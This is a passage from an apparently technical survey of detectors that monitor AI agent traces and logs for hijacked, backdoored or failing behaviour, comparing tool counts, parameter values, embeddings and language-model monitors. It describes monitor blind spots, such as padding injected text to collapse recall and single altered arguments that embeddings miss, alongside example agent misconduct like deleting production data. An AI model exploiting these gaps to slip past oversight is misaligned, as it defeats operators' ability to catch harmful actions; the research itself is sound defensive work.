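The metadata therefore omit the total number of calls, but they include response lengths and hashes, which a count vector lacks. The hash mainly lets a detector recognise an exact repeat. It is little help in judging an argument, because `/tmp/build` and `/srv/prod-db` get unrelated numbers, as would two harmless folders.

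All the detectors were supervised. For the main test, Zavrak used *task-disjoint* splits, a kind of group-disjoint split in which no task occurs in both the training and the test set. The scores on RAS-Eval are averages over three runs:

| Detector | Features | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE | Metadata | 0.640 |
| GraphSAGE | Content | 0.917 |
| Neural network without links between calls | Content | 0.896 |
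| Logistic regression | Content | 0.917 |
| Random forest | Content | 0.974 |
| XGBoost | Content | 0.975 |

GraphSAGE, a neural network, also uses links between two calls when they are consecutive or when the later call's arguments repeat part of the earlier call's result. These links barely helped. The two tree ensembles did best with just the mean and maximum of the embeddings over the session.

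The best comparison is 0.640 on metadata against 0.917 on content, because Zavrak didn't run the tree ensembles on metadata. This gap of 0.28 is approximate. The metadata score varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.106, and another of Zavrak's tables attributes the 0.640 to a different network, which scored 0.891 on content. If that table is right, the gap is 0.25, which is still far larger than any difference between the networks.

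Most of the attacks replace an argument or a result without changing the choice of tools, which largely explains why the metadata contain little sign of them. By contrast, the HDFS researchers labelled count vectors, so a detector using counts was almost certain to do well. Neither dataset shows how often unsafe agents in deployment change the counts.

### Tasks that give away the label

With a random split, the metadata score rose from 0.640 to 0.898. A network given content rose less, from 0.891 to 0.992.

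Sessions of the same task tend to use the same tools, so the tool names can identify the task. Repeated argument hashes make it even easier to recognise. Recognising the task helps a detector if attacks are more common in some tasks than in others. Suppose that 95% of the sessions in a file-management task are attacks, but only 60% of those in an alarm-clock task. A detector trained on both tasks can rank every file session above every alarm session and score better than chance, even if it can't distinguish attacks from normal use within either task.

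Zavrak calls this "task memorisation". Repeated count vectors inflate scores on random splits of server logs in a similar way, but task memorisation doesn't require two sessions to have identical counts. An operator whose agents get new tasks every week should expect a result closer to the lower score.

### A single altered argument

Content features worked better for some attacks than others. In one run, GraphSAGE with content features detected 87% of the attacks that changed both arguments and results, 82% of those that changed only results, and 37% (21 of 57 sessions) of those that changed only arguments.

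Zavrak explains that replacing one file path or document number shifts the embedding only slightly, and the shift may be within the normal range. A detector can therefore receive the changed path or number and still miss the attack. The sample is small, but this kind of case matters for catching an agent that deletes the wrong folder.

ATBench was harder than RAS-Eval overall. The best detector on ATBench, a random forest on content, had an AUROC of 0.784, even though the split didn't separate tasks. Zavrak attributes the difficulty to its short sessions and subtler attacks.

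The high scores on RAS-Eval may also be partly due to the models that produced the sessions. Eight language models generated the benign sessions, but all the attacks targeted one of them, glm-4-flash. A detector could therefore learn that model's writing style instead of signs of an attack. Zavrak found that the metadata don't reveal the model (AUROC 0.41), but this check didn't cover the content.

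A detector trained on agent traces from one language model can fail on traces from another. Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, collected 1,198 traces from agents based on six language models. Half of the traces contained a *backdoor*, meaning harmful behaviour that a particular input triggers. Sanna's detectors used 51 features, including timing, tool counts, tool order and data sizes. They were 92.7% accurate on traces from the model they were trained on, but 49.2% accurate on traces from the others, which is no better than guessing. Timing differed most between models, while the order of actions was more stable. Accuracy was 90.6% when the detector was trained on all six models and its input included which model had produced each trace.

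Zavrak's detectors also need labelled attacks. In a separate test on RAS-Eval, a network given content had an AUROC of 0.944 with all the training labels, 0.800 with a tenth of them and 0.584 with a hundredth. Pretraining the network on unlabelled benign sessions didn't make up for the missing labels.

### Tool counts against the full text

In the more recent *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) used actual counts, giving each tool a coordinate that holds its number of calls. They trained detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic runs, with and without prompt injections, that involve 103 tools.

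Logistic regression on the counts alone had an AUROC of 0.777. It scored 0.788 on tasks absent from training, so there was no sign of task memorisation. Abbasi and colleagues point out that all tasks in a domain, such as banking or e-mail, share one set of tools. The task is therefore harder to identify from the tool names than it is in RAS-Eval.

Counts probably work better here because a hijacked agent usually has to take extra actions for the attacker. The table compares counts with richer inputs. The "behavioural features" are ten numbers that don't identify any tool, such as the lengths of the run and the tool results.

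| Input | AUROC on AgentDrift | AUROC on AgentDojo after training on AgentDrift |
|---|---|---|
| Tool counts | 0.777 | – |
| Behavioural features | 0.830 | 0.482 |
| Counts and behavioural features | 0.879 | 0.473 |
| Tool sequence and behavioural features | 0.936 | 0.513 |
| Full text, weighted by TF-IDF | 0.999 | 0.520 |

The advantage of content in the first column did not carry over to the second, which gives results on AgentDojo, another benchmark of prompt injections with recorded runs of five models. Every detector trained on AgentDrift performed at about chance level on AgentDojo's traces, including the one that read the full text.

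That detector had learned how the benchmark's creators generated their data. For example, the word "2026" appears in 74% of the benign training runs but in fewer than 5% of the attacked ones. Removing the digits hardly changed the score, because many other words give similar clues. AgentDojo has a different shortcut, since five fixed phrases from the injected instructions occur in 99.6% of the hijacked runs and in none of the benign ones. Searching for them gives an AUROC of 0.998.

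A near-perfect score for content features on a single benchmark is therefore weak evidence that they detect unsafe behaviour. The same doubt applies to Zavrak's results, which don't include training the detector on one dataset and testing it on another.

Content can still help a detector that isn't trained on either benchmark. AlignmentCheck, a published monitor, uses a language model to judge from the user's request and the agent's actions whether the latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. Its input includes tool names and arguments but not results. On AgentDojo, its AUROC was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. These figures may be slightly optimistic because the monitor's developers had also evaluated it on AgentDojo. On AgentDrift, its AUROC was 0.856 and 0.817 respectively, slightly below the AUROC from combining counts and behavioural features.

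### When the agent gets new tools

A run that uses only new tools becomes a vector of zeros in the count features. To measure the effect, Abbasi and colleagues hid a growing share of AgentDrift's tool names from the detectors at test time.

Adding counts to the behavioural features raised AUROC from 0.830 to 0.879 when all the tool names were available. This advantage disappeared when about half of the calls were to unfamiliar tools. When all the calls were to unfamiliar tools, adding counts made detection worse, with the combined detector scoring 0.787.

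It also raised more false alarms, flagging 66% of harmless runs, up from 19%. Almost no training runs had tool counts of all zeros, and logistic regression happened to treat such counts as a sign of attack. An update that replaces an agent's tools could therefore give reviewers far more false alarms, whereas new templates in BGL led some count-based detectors to miss alerts. Abbasi and colleagues partly fixed the problem by adding a second copy of every training run with its tool counts set to zero. The combined detector then did about as well as one using only the behavioural features.

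Those features have their own weakness because they depend heavily on the length of the tool results, which tend to be shorter in AgentDrift's attacked runs. An attacker can lengthen them by writing a longer injection. Adding 1,200 characters to the injected text reduced the combined detector's recall from 77% to 3%. Abbasi and colleagues tested only the effect on the score, not whether the longer injections would still hijack an agent.

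### Loops, errors and unfinished work

Structural features work best when an agent repeats itself or runs into errors. In *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) studied a stock-market assistant and a research-and-writing assistant, each made up of several agents. They computed 16 features per trace, including the time taken and the number of steps, tool calls, tokens and different agents.

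XGBoost classified 98% of the stock-market traces and 95% of the research traces correctly. A one-class method trained only on normal traces classified 96% and 90% correctly. Labeling every trace anomalous would have been correct for 62% and 64% of the traces.

The labels make these results less impressive than they look. Pathak and colleagues labelled a trace as anomalous if it contained an error, departed from the path an expert expected, or called any agent or tool more than once. The last rule labels a trace as anomalous even if an assistant had good reason to search the web twice. A detector that receives the number of calls and the number of different steps can largely reconstruct this rule.

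Repeated prompts may also have helped. The stock-market data come from 525 prompts, each run with three system prompts and three language models. That makes 4,725 traces, which matches the class counts, although the paper gives the total as 4,275. If the traces were split at random, nearly every prompt in the test set also appeared in the training set.

XGBoost missed 13 of the 438 anomalies in the stock-market test set, and the one-class method missed the same 13 and three more. In the hard-to-detect cases, the agent took a short but wrong path with no loop or error, and the features of these traces were close to those of normal ones.

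Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, used a better definition of failure. Their agent served simulated airline and retail customers, and a run counted as successful only if the database ended up in the right state. In most of the failures, the agent simply stopped early or handed the customer to a person, without any error message. The detectors in this table used no labelled failures:

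| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Repeated cycles | 0.670 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
| Text embedding | 0.551 |
| The agent model's internal activations | 0.787 |

In Naagarajan and Streif's experiment, counting steps worked better than embedding the text. They used MiniLM for the embedding, as Zavrak did, but scored each run by its distance from the average successful run instead of training a classifier on labelled examples. The embedding score's AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.547 when they changed the language model that played the customer.

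Step counts were not reliable either, with an AUROC of 0.769 on airline runs but 0.585 on retail runs. Failed airline runs tended to have longer transcripts than successful ones, while failed retail runs had slightly shorter ones. An alarm for long runs that helped at the airline would therefore not help in retail. The strongest signal came from the language model's internal activations, which an ordinary trace doesn't contain.

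### Familiar sequences with the wrong content

TraceAegis checks both the order and the meaning of an agent's tool calls, and Liu and colleagues tested how well it detects each kind of violation. The system first learns which tools normally come before others. Tools that occur in either order, such as the hospital agent's orthopaedics and psychiatry tools, go on the same level. It then cuts each run into short sequences, and a language model summarises when each one is appropriate. One rule might be that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics. To pass, a new run must consist of familiar sequences and satisfy their rules.

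For the hospital agent, the researchers created 150 abnormal runs with a new tool sequence and 150 with a familiar one. Neither tool order nor counts can expose the second group. These are the numbers found with two different language models:

| Detector | New sequence | Familiar sequence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B alone | 113 of 150 | 120 of 150 |
| TraceAegis with GPT-OSS-120B | 142 of 150 | 149 of 150 |
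| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 120 of 150 | 113 of 150 |
| TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 | 141 of 150 | 148 of 150 |

The order of the tools was normal, so the high scores in the last column come from the rules about content. But structure helped the model write good rules. Without the division into short sequences, the F1 score with GPT-OSS-120B fell from 0.948 to 0.499. In one example, the model mixed up the rules for three hospital departments.

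Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis on a company's agent for finding software vulnerabilities while an internal team attacked the agent. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 abnormal runs. In one attack, instructions hidden in a configuration file made the agent write its report before it had verified the results. The tools and their counts could be the same as usual, but their order was different. In another, the attacker replaced a normal web address with a script that opened an outside connection, which changed only an argument. The published result covers the planted anomalies but doesn't include a false-alarm rate for the company's normal runs.

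In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used no separate structural features. They trained a language model with four billion parameters to read a whole run and identify the first wrong step. To create anomalies, they took successful runs, altered one step, and had another model continue from there. The alterations included wrong tool parameters, loops, and continuing after the task was finished or had become impossible. The resulting dataset has 63,484 runs, half of them anomalous.

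Training raised the model's *macro-F1*, the average of its F1 scores for normal and anomalous runs, from 0.70 to 0.82. The trained model located the faulty step in 54% of cases, up from 6% before training. The untrained model had, for example, overlooked a repeated cleaning action because the agent still reached its goal.

The training carried over to new kinds of task reasonably well. The verifier reached a macro-F1 of 0.83 on runs in which an agent acts in a simulated physical environment after training only on the other four domains. This was almost the same as with training on all five, although it found the exact step less often (38% against 53%). The main results combine wrong arguments with loops and other errors, so they don't show how well the verifier detects a single bad argument. The comparison models had at most eight billion parameters, and those in the TraceAegis test are old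 by late-2026 standards too, so current models may need less help.

### False alarms outside the test set

Most of these experiments use data in which anomalies are common. Abbasi and colleagues reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors for agent traces. They found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test data, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

The precision of Zavrak's best detector, XGBoost on content, depends heavily on how common attacks are. The detector had a recall of 92.7% and a false-positive rate of 7.1%. In RAS-Eval, where 86% of sessions are attacks, these rates give a precision of about 0.99. If 1% of sessions were attacks, precision would be about 0.12. With ten attacks in a million sessions, there would be about 7,700 false alarms for every attack found.

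The balance of the training data also matters. In *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, Del Rosario (2026) fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter language model to recognise attacks in OpenTelemetry traces. The model correctly answered 74% of a set of multiple-choice questions on security. Del Rosario then had it classify 30 traces as benign, suspicious or malicious. Zavrak's overview wrongly lists the detector as XGBoost or a random forest.

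The model labelled nine of the 15 malicious traces malicious, but also ten of the 15 benign ones, a false-positive rate of 66.7%. It labelled the other five benign traces suspicious, so it cleared none of them. In one false alarm, an agent queried a database, made a PDF and e-mailed the report, which the model flagged as data theft. Del Rosario blames the training data, an estimated 90% of which concerned attacks. Adding an instruction that most business workflows are harmless changed nothing. With only 15 benign traces, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be between about 40% and 85%, but even 40% would be far too high for daily use.

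Detectors with better training data still raise many false alarms when attacks are rare. If 2% of runs were attacks, tool counts with behavioural features would have a precision of 0.076 on AgentDrift, or about 12 false alarms for each true one. The precision would be 0.117 if all the harmless runs were ordinary, and 0.039 if they were all ones made to resemble attacks. At the same attack rate, AlignmentCheck would have a precision of 0.096 on AgentDojo with Llama 3.3 70B. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 it would have a precision of 0.320, or about two false alarms for each hijacked run it finds.

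## Features that keep parameter values and message text

Simple statistics and hand-written rules can make use of tool arguments without a neural network and with very little compute. Every method below needs a log that contains the arguments or message text, so operators first have to change the default settings that leave these out.

### Statistics on parameter values

A program can count parameter values much as a count vector counts templates. For each template $t$ and each position $p$ where it has a parameter, the program records how often each value occurred in training. The rarity of a value $v$ is then

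$$r(v)=-\ln\frac{n_{t,p}(v)}{N_{t,p}}$$

where $n_{t,p}(v)$ is the number of times that $v$ occurred in that position and $N_{t,p}$ is the number of values recorded there.

Suppose an agent ran `rm -r` 10,000 times in training, and the program records only the top-level folder of each path. The folder was `/tmp` 9,900 times, `/home` 99 times and `/srv` once. Deleting `/tmp/build`, as in session A, scores 0.01, while deleting `/srv/prod-db`, as in session B, scores 9.2. This feature separates the two sessions even though their count vectors are identical.

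The program has to keep separate counts of parameter values for each template. An agent may read files in `/srv` thousands of times a day, so a single set of counts for all tools would make deleting the folder look harmless. Separate counts are easier to keep for agent traces than for server logs because the arguments usually have names, such as `to` or `amount`, but the program still has to split shell commands into their parts.

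Frequencies are less useful for amounts, since nearly every amount may be new. For numbers, the program can store the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ and compute $z=(v-\mu)/\sigma$ for each value $v$. If payments average $40 with a standard deviation of $15, a payment of $250,000 is more than 16,000 standard deviations above the mean. A payment of $60 that should have been $4 looks normal, because it is 1.3 standard deviations above the mean.

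A value that has not appeared before has a count of zero, so its rarity is undefined. How suspicious it is depends on the field. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next value is new is roughly the share of observations whose value has occurred exactly once. If 10,000 calls include one cloud region that occurred once, the chance of a new region is about 0.01%, so a new region deserves attention. If they include 6,000 file paths that occurred once, the chance of a new path is about 60%, so a new path doesn't deserve attention on its own.

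*DeepLog*, by Du, Li and colleagues, uses a separate model for each template's values. According to *Log-based Anomaly Detection of Enterprise Software* (2023), this model represents each message by its values and the time since the previous message. An LSTM predicts the next set of numbers, and the detector compares the prediction with what the program logged. Unlike a fixed range, the prediction can take recent values into account. The comparison can also reveal unusual timing, such as 50 payments in a minute. However, the method only works for values that follow a pattern, so it can't predict values such as a new customer's address.

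All these statistics miss harmful values that are common. If an agent sends customer records to the same wrong address every night, the address soon looks normal. They also miss an ordinary-looking account number that the agent copied from a stranger's e-mail.

### Rules on arguments

A rule states directly what an agent may not do, so it needs no training data and doesn't depend on rarity. An operator might write these three:

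| Tool | Rule | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| `run_shell` | Delete only inside `/tmp` | Deleting `/srv/prod-db` |
| `send_email` | Write only to addresses in the customer database or the user's request | Sending a report to a stranger |
| `pay` | Pay no more than $500 without approval | Paying $250,000 instead of $4 |

The e-mail rule would catch the nightly message to a wrong address every night, starting with the first. If the rule runs before the tool call instead of on the finished log, it can also block the message.

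Rules catch only the errors that someone anticipated. They miss a payment of $400 instead of $4 if both amounts are within the limit. A rule that searches for `/srv` in deletion commands misses an agent that first runs `cd /srv` and then `rm -r prod-db`, unless the program tracks the current folder. Some rules also need facts from outside the log, such as the list of production volumes in the PocketOS case.

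Companies already use rules to monitor ordinary software. For *How Industry Tackles Anomalies during Runtime* (2024), Steidl, Dornauer and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners from 12 companies that monitor running software, and all of them used rules. One described a crash when a user entered an enormous number, probably by holding down a key too long. A limit on that input could have caught the problem. The interviews show that rules are practical, but not how many anomalies they find, and none of the examples involves an AI agent.

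### Words and character sequences

A detector can also skip the parser and count the words in each raw line. This keeps the word "interrupt" in `machine check interrupt`, where Drain would replace it with a wildcard, and keeps `rm` and `ls` distinct. A variant is to count character trigrams, which are all the runs of three characters, so "Stopping" gives "Sto", "top", "opp" and so on. Trigrams help with new words because a new name such as `prod-db2` shares most of its trigrams with `prod-db`.

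Word counts lose word order. "Transfer from savings to checking" and "transfer from checking to savings" have the same counts, although the money moves in opposite directions.

Nyyssölä and colleagues found that words and trigrams did better than templates on average. Words were also the fastest features to create, taking an average of 31 seconds per dataset, compared with 104 for templates and 186 for trigrams. On BGL, the fastest combination processed all 4.7 million lines in about 51 seconds on a desktop computer, including training and testing the detector.

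However, these results don't show how well the detectors would use numeric values, because the program removed those values first. To keep the vocabulary small, it replaced every digit with 0 and shortened each run of zeros to a single 0. Payments of `4` and `250000` both become `0`, and the address `10.251.42.84` becomes `0.0.0.0`. A path such as `/srv/prod-db` stays the same because it contains no digits. An operator who copies this pipeline would lose amounts, account numbers and network addresses, even without using a parser.

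### Embeddings of the full text

An embedding of the full message can also reflect what its words mean, so it may place an unfamiliar error message near similar ones. Le and Zhang's NeuralLog, the detector that skips parsing, uses BERT, an older language model. BERT splits rare words into familiar pieces and computes a vector for each piece in its context. NeuralLog averages these vectors to get one for the whole message, and a Transformer then classifies the sequence of message vectors as normal or anomalous.

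Le and Zhang compared this with two versions that used Drain's templates, one with only template numbers and one with the templates' text. For the three supercomputer logs, they trained on the first 80% and tested on the rest. The F1 scores were:

| Log | Template numbers | Template text | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDFS | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| BGL | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Thunderbird | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
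| Spirit | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Most of the gain on BGL and Thunderbird came from using the templates' wording. The further gain from using the full text is weak evidence about whether parameter values help, because NeuralLog removes words that contain digits. Part of that further gain may come from the severity level and component name, which NeuralLog also uses as input.

#### How an embedding can hide a wrong recipient

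Even if the text keeps every value, the embedding may barely change when one value does. Take a constructed example in which an agent sends an e-mail of 40 different words, one of them the recipient's address. As a simplification, give each word a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the others, and let the message vector be their average. If two messages of $n$ words differ in $k$ of them, the cosine similarity of their vectors is

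$$\frac{n-k}{n}$$

This similarity is 1 for identical messages and 0 for messages with no word in common. Replacing the client's address with a stranger's gives 39/40, or 0.975. Rewording eight words of the greeting gives 32/40, or 0.80. A detector that measures distance from normal messages would therefore give the reworded greeting a higher anomaly score than the wrong recipient. Averaging over all the messages in a session would shrink the effect of the address further.

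Real language models compute word vectors in context, so the numbers would differ. But the example fits Zavrak's finding that a detector with content embeddings missed most attacks that changed only arguments. Embedding the address separately would keep the other words from obscuring it, but the detector would still need information about who is allowed to receive the report.

#### Separate encodings for text and values

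Lu and Wu (2024), in *TPLogAD*, keep the two kinds of information apart. Their detector computes one vector from the wording of the template and another from the values, which it encodes by type:

| Type of value | Encoding |
|---|---|
| Time | A point on a circle, so that 23:00 and 01:00 are close together |
| User | A number computed from a hash of the user's name |
| Quantity | The number of standard deviations from the mean |
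| State, such as "connected" | A different code for each state |
| Resource, such as a file path | A vector based on TF-IDF |

A neural network examines 20 consecutive messages for unusual template sequences and 100 messages with the same template for unusual values. Adding the values raised F1 from 0.93 to 0.95 on BGL, from 0.95 to 0.97 on Spirit, and by 0.01 on both HDFS and Thunderbird. These gains are small, but the templates in these logs already reveal nearly all the labelled anomalies.

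Two of the design choices could cause trouble with agents. The detector replaces a new template with the most similar known one, so it might treat the first call to `export_all` as a call to a harmless export tool. This replacement is meant to prevent false alarms after software updates, and the detector did cope well with them. Trained on only 40% of BGL, it had an F1 of 0.83, while the four other detectors scored between 0.37 and 0.46. The detector also encodes users by hashing their names, and unrelated names can have similar hashes by chance, so a stranger may look like a regular client.

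#### NLLog and the cost of masking

NLLog, by Ndichu and colleagues, rewrites templates as sentences, with placeholders for the values, and embeds them. A tree ensemble classifies the weighted average of these embeddings. The detector also ranks the sentences that contributed most to the classification, so reviewers know where to start.

On a random split of BGL, using sentences instead of template identifiers raised F1 from 0.885 to 0.970 and reduced the false-positive rate from 2.4% to 0.2%. On HDFS, both versions scored 0.998, but 36 of the 44 templates needed their own manually written wording rules. Without those rules, F1 fell to 0.695.

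Ndichu and colleagues write that one limitation of NLLog is that it loses rare values, because masking hides unusual addresses and identifiers. They suggest combining its scores with statistics on how often each value occurs. For an agent, NLLog would flag unusual kinds of action, and the value statistics would flag unusual targets.

### Language models that read the session

A large language model can process the whole session as text and connect its parts. It could detect that the agent took an account number from a stranger's e-mail or deleted a folder before making the backup.

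Some of these readers keep all the values. *LogICL* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) skips the parser so that the model can use details such as addresses and block names. It gives the model a few labelled sessions as examples, chosen because they reduced the model's errors on other sessions. In three of four tests with few labels from the monitored system, these examples worked better than ones chosen at random or by similarity.

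*LLM-Enhanced Log Anomaly Detection* (Patel, 2026) compares accuracy, time and cost on HDFS, BGL, Thunderbird and Spirit. The GPT-4 prompt used in this comparison described the system, gave timing information and listed typical signs of trouble, but included no labelled examples.

| Detector | F1 on the four logs | Time per prediction | API cost per 1,000 predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain and random forest | 0.86–0.95 | 0.3 ms | None |
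| DeBERTa, trained on labelled logs | 0.95–0.99 | 12.4 ms | None |
| Llama 3 8B, run locally without examples | 0.77–0.84 | 156 ms | None |
| GPT-4, detailed prompt | 0.84–0.91 | 890 ms | $8.40 |

DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, did best when there were many labels. With only 1% of the HDFS labels, GPT-4 scored 0.891, DeBERTa 0.824 and the random forest 0.713. Large models are therefore most attractive to operators who have few labelled anomalies, as those monitoring agents usually do.

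The prompt makes the task easier than it would be with agents, because the signs of trouble it lists include words such as "error" and "fatal". The log of an agent that e-mails a report to a stranger may contain neither word. Patel also found that the large models gave different answers about the same session on repeated runs, and that they struggled with unusual numbers, such as memory values, when they didn't know the system's normal range. All these models are old by late-2026 standards. Current ones are probably more accurate and their prices differ, so the table is mainly useful for comparing orders of magnitude.

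In their review of log analysis with language models, Ma and colleagues list delay, cost, privacy, invented explanations and limits on input length as obstacles to everyday use. A model also has only the information in the session, so unless the operator specifies which volumes hold production data, it must infer this from the volumes' names.

### Objections to keeping the values

**There are too many different values.** When Le and Zhang split the BGL log after 60% of its lines, the later part contained 384,730 distinct words, and 94% of them had not occurred before. These new words appeared in 8.5% of the later lines, so an alarm for every new word would be useless.

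A program can reduce the problem by grouping values, for example by storing only the top-level folder of a path, the domain of an e-mail address or the number of digits in an amount. Grouping loses detail, however. A stranger and a client may both use Gmail, and their domains would then be the same. For fields where most values occur only once, the program can ignore new values.

**Harmless new values cause false alarms.** If 5% of a million daily sessions contain an e-mail to a new recipient, a first-seen rule raises 50,000 alarms a day. The program can check new addresses against the user's request and the customer database, and raise an alarm only if the address is in neither. This check also recovers some of the lost information about where a value came from.

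Parameter values may be private. Ndichu and colleagues mention that masking reduces the exposure of sensitive data, and Lu and Wu hash user names for the same reason. A program can still recognise repeated or first-seen values from their hashes, but it cannot tell whether two paths are similar or an amount is too high. Someone who can guess an address can also hash the guess and check whether it matches. Adding a secret key to the hash stops outsiders from doing this. Another option is to run the checks before deleting the values and store only the results, such as whether the recipient is in the customer database.

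**Full text takes more space than features derived from it.** Suppose a million sessions a day contain 50 tool calls each, and each call has 4,000 characters of arguments, about the most that Claude Code logs. At one byte per character, that is 200 gigabytes a day. One MiniLM vector per session takes about 1.5 gigabytes a day, and one vector of 20 counts per session takes about 80 megabytes. An operator could keep the full text for a month and the features for longer, but couldn't compute new features for sessions whose text had been deleted.

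Having a language model read everything is too expensive. At Patel's GPT-4 rates, a million predictions a day would cost $8,400 and take 247 hours of processing. Operators can avoid most of this cost by using the model only on sessions that cheaper methods have selected.

### A layered arrangement

*KRONE* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector of this kind. It splits each sequence of templates into short pieces according to the component, action and status that the templates describe. It immediately accepts any piece that occurred in normal training data. It sends only unfamiliar pieces to ChatGPT-3.5, which compares them with similar normal ones, and it stores the answers for reuse.

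On a reduced version of HDFS, KRONE made 496 calls to the language model. A method that sent every session to the model made 27,316 calls and had a lower F1 (0.57 against KRONE's 0.96). On a log from ByteDance's cloud service, matching familiar pieces alone had an F1 of 0.88, and adding the language model raised it to 0.93. But KRONE works on Drain's templates, so if its training data contained session A, it would pass session B as familiar, and the language model would never receive the record of the deleted database.

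An operator of agents could add parameter values to the first layer. The example here is again the company with a million sessions a day, ten of them harmful, and reviewers who can read 100. The times and costs below are based on measurements for Drain with a random forest, NLLog (about 10 ms per session) and GPT-4. The number of sessions each layer selects is an assumption.

| Layer | Sessions checked | Sessions selected | Harmful sessions selected | Processing time | API cost |
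|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts, value statistics and rules | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 6 of 10 | 5 minutes | None |
| Embeddings | 50,000 | 2,000 | 5 of 6 | 8 minutes | None |
| Language model | 2,000 | 100 | 4 of 5 | 30 minutes | $16.80 |

With the layers, the language model costs $16.80 a day instead of $8,400. Both figures assume that each session needs only one prediction, and Patel's predictions on the supercomputer logs covered only 20 lines each. If sessions were 400 lines long, each would need 20 predictions, and the daily cost would rise to $336 with the layers and $168,000 without them.

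Sessions that break a rule should skip the embedding layer and go straight to the language model or a reviewer. Otherwise, the embedding layer could discard a session that a rule had already flagged, because one wrong argument may barely change the embedding.

The reviewers in this example find four of the ten harmful sessions. If $r_1$ is the recall of the first layer, and $r_2$ and $r_3$ are the recalls of the later layers on the harmful sessions that reach them, the overall recall is

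$$r_1 r_2 r_3=\frac{6}{10}\times\frac{5}{6}\times\frac{4}{5}=0.4$$

This can never exceed $r_1$. Even a perfect language model would find at most six of the ten harmful sessions, because the first layer scored the other four as normal and discarded them. If that layer used only counts and selected two harmful sessions, the model could find at most two.

Each day, the company could also send the language model a random 1,000 of the 950,000 sessions that the first layer discards, for another $8.40. With four harmful sessions among the 950,000, the sample would include one about every 237 days on average, so sampling is a poor way to catch a single deleted database.

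Sampling works much better for mistakes that agents repeat. If an update makes agents send e-mails to a wrong address in 1% of the discarded sessions, about ten of those sessions will be in the first day's sample. Once a reviewer confirms one, the company can write a rule that checks every session for that address.

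## How to test count features for agent monitoring

An operator who already collects tool counts will want to know how many harmful sessions those counts miss before paying for anything more. The published experiments can't show this, because each benchmark's creators decided which attacks would change the counts. The four-step test proposed below combines methods that researchers have mostly used separately. It needs traces from the operator's own agents and a set of sessions known to be harmful.

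### Step one: a collision audit

Two sessions collide if their count vectors are identical. A collision audit measures how often harmful sessions collide with harmless ones, without training a detector:

1. Collect the harmful sessions and as many harmless ones as possible, ideally several weeks' worth.
2. Compute every session's count vector, using the parser and settings that the detector would use.
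3. Group the sessions with identical vectors, and count the harmful and harmless ones in each group.
4. Report the share of harmful sessions whose group also contains a harmless session.

If group $v$ has $h_v$ harmful and $n_v$ harmless sessions, the collision share is

$$C=\frac{\sum_{v:\,n_v>0}h_v}{\sum_v h_v}$$

Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Sessions with the same count vector | Harmful | Harmless |
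|---|---|---|
| Grant access to an outside account | 4 | 0 |
| Search, retry, pay | 3 | 7 |
| Read a file, send an e-mail | 5 | 995 |
| List a folder, delete it | 8 | 40,000 |
| All other vectors | 0 | 58,998 |

Sixteen of the 20 harmful sessions collide, so $C$ is 80%. A detector that uses only these counts can find at most four harmful sessions before it raises a false alarm.

The same table gives the best possible result for a given review budget. With 100 reviews, reviewers do best by reading the 4 sessions in the first group, the 10 in the second and 86 of the 1,000 in the third. They would find 4 + 3 + 0.43 harmful sessions on average, or 37% of the total. No detector that scores each session from its counts, TF-IDF vector or template embedding can do better on these data.

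A low collision share is much less informative than a high one. An agent that makes 400 calls per run may never produce the same vector twice, so $C$ would be zero even if its harmful runs closely resembled harmless ones. For long runs, the operator can repeat the audit with counts grouped into ranges, such as 2–5 and 6–20. The result is closer to what a detector could learn, though it is no longer a strict limit.

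The share also depends on the number of harmless sessions. If a vector occurs in one in 5,000 harmless runs, a pool of 1,000 will probably not contain it, and a harmful run with that vector will look unique. The operator should therefore check whether $C$ is still rising as they add more weeks of runs.

Reading 100,000 sessions to confirm that they are harmless is impractical. If harm is rare, a test can treat unlabelled sessions as harmless, provided reviewers read a sample from each group of sessions with the same counts that includes a known harmful one. Otherwise, if the agent repeats a harmful mistake every night, the test would count the unlabelled repeats as harmless sessions that happen to match the harmful one's counts.

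The labels must come from something other than the counts, such as the arguments or the final state of a database. Only 1.9% of the anomalous sessions in HDFS have the same counts as a normal session, but its creators assigned labels by count vector.

### Step two: matched pairs

The audit measures only the total loss. To explain it, the operator can use matched pairs, in which a harmful and a harmless session differ in only one respect.

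*Agent Safety From Within* includes a strict version of this method. Its 180 pairs come from a benchmark of tool-calling traces that Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceSafe*, built around 12 categories of risk. Only the description of the called tool differs within each pair, as in the earlier example of a Twitter login. The experiment measures *rank accuracy*, which is how often a detector gives the harmful member the higher score, with ties counting as half:

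$$R=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{1}[g(x_i^+)>g(x_i^-)]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[g(x_i^+)=g(x_i^-)]\right)$$

Here $g$ is the detector's score, and $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$ are the harmful and harmless members of pair $i$. Guessing gives 0.5. A detector based on tool counts would also get exactly 0.5 on these pairs, because it gives both members of each pair the same score.

A detector could do well on such pairs just by flagging any edited trace. The experiment therefore included a placebo, the same edit applied to a tool the agent never called. A signal from inside one language model ranked the harmful version above the original in 98% of pairs and above the placebo in 96%. It ranked the placebo above the original in only 54%, so it was responding to more than the edit.

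An operator's pairs need similar controls:

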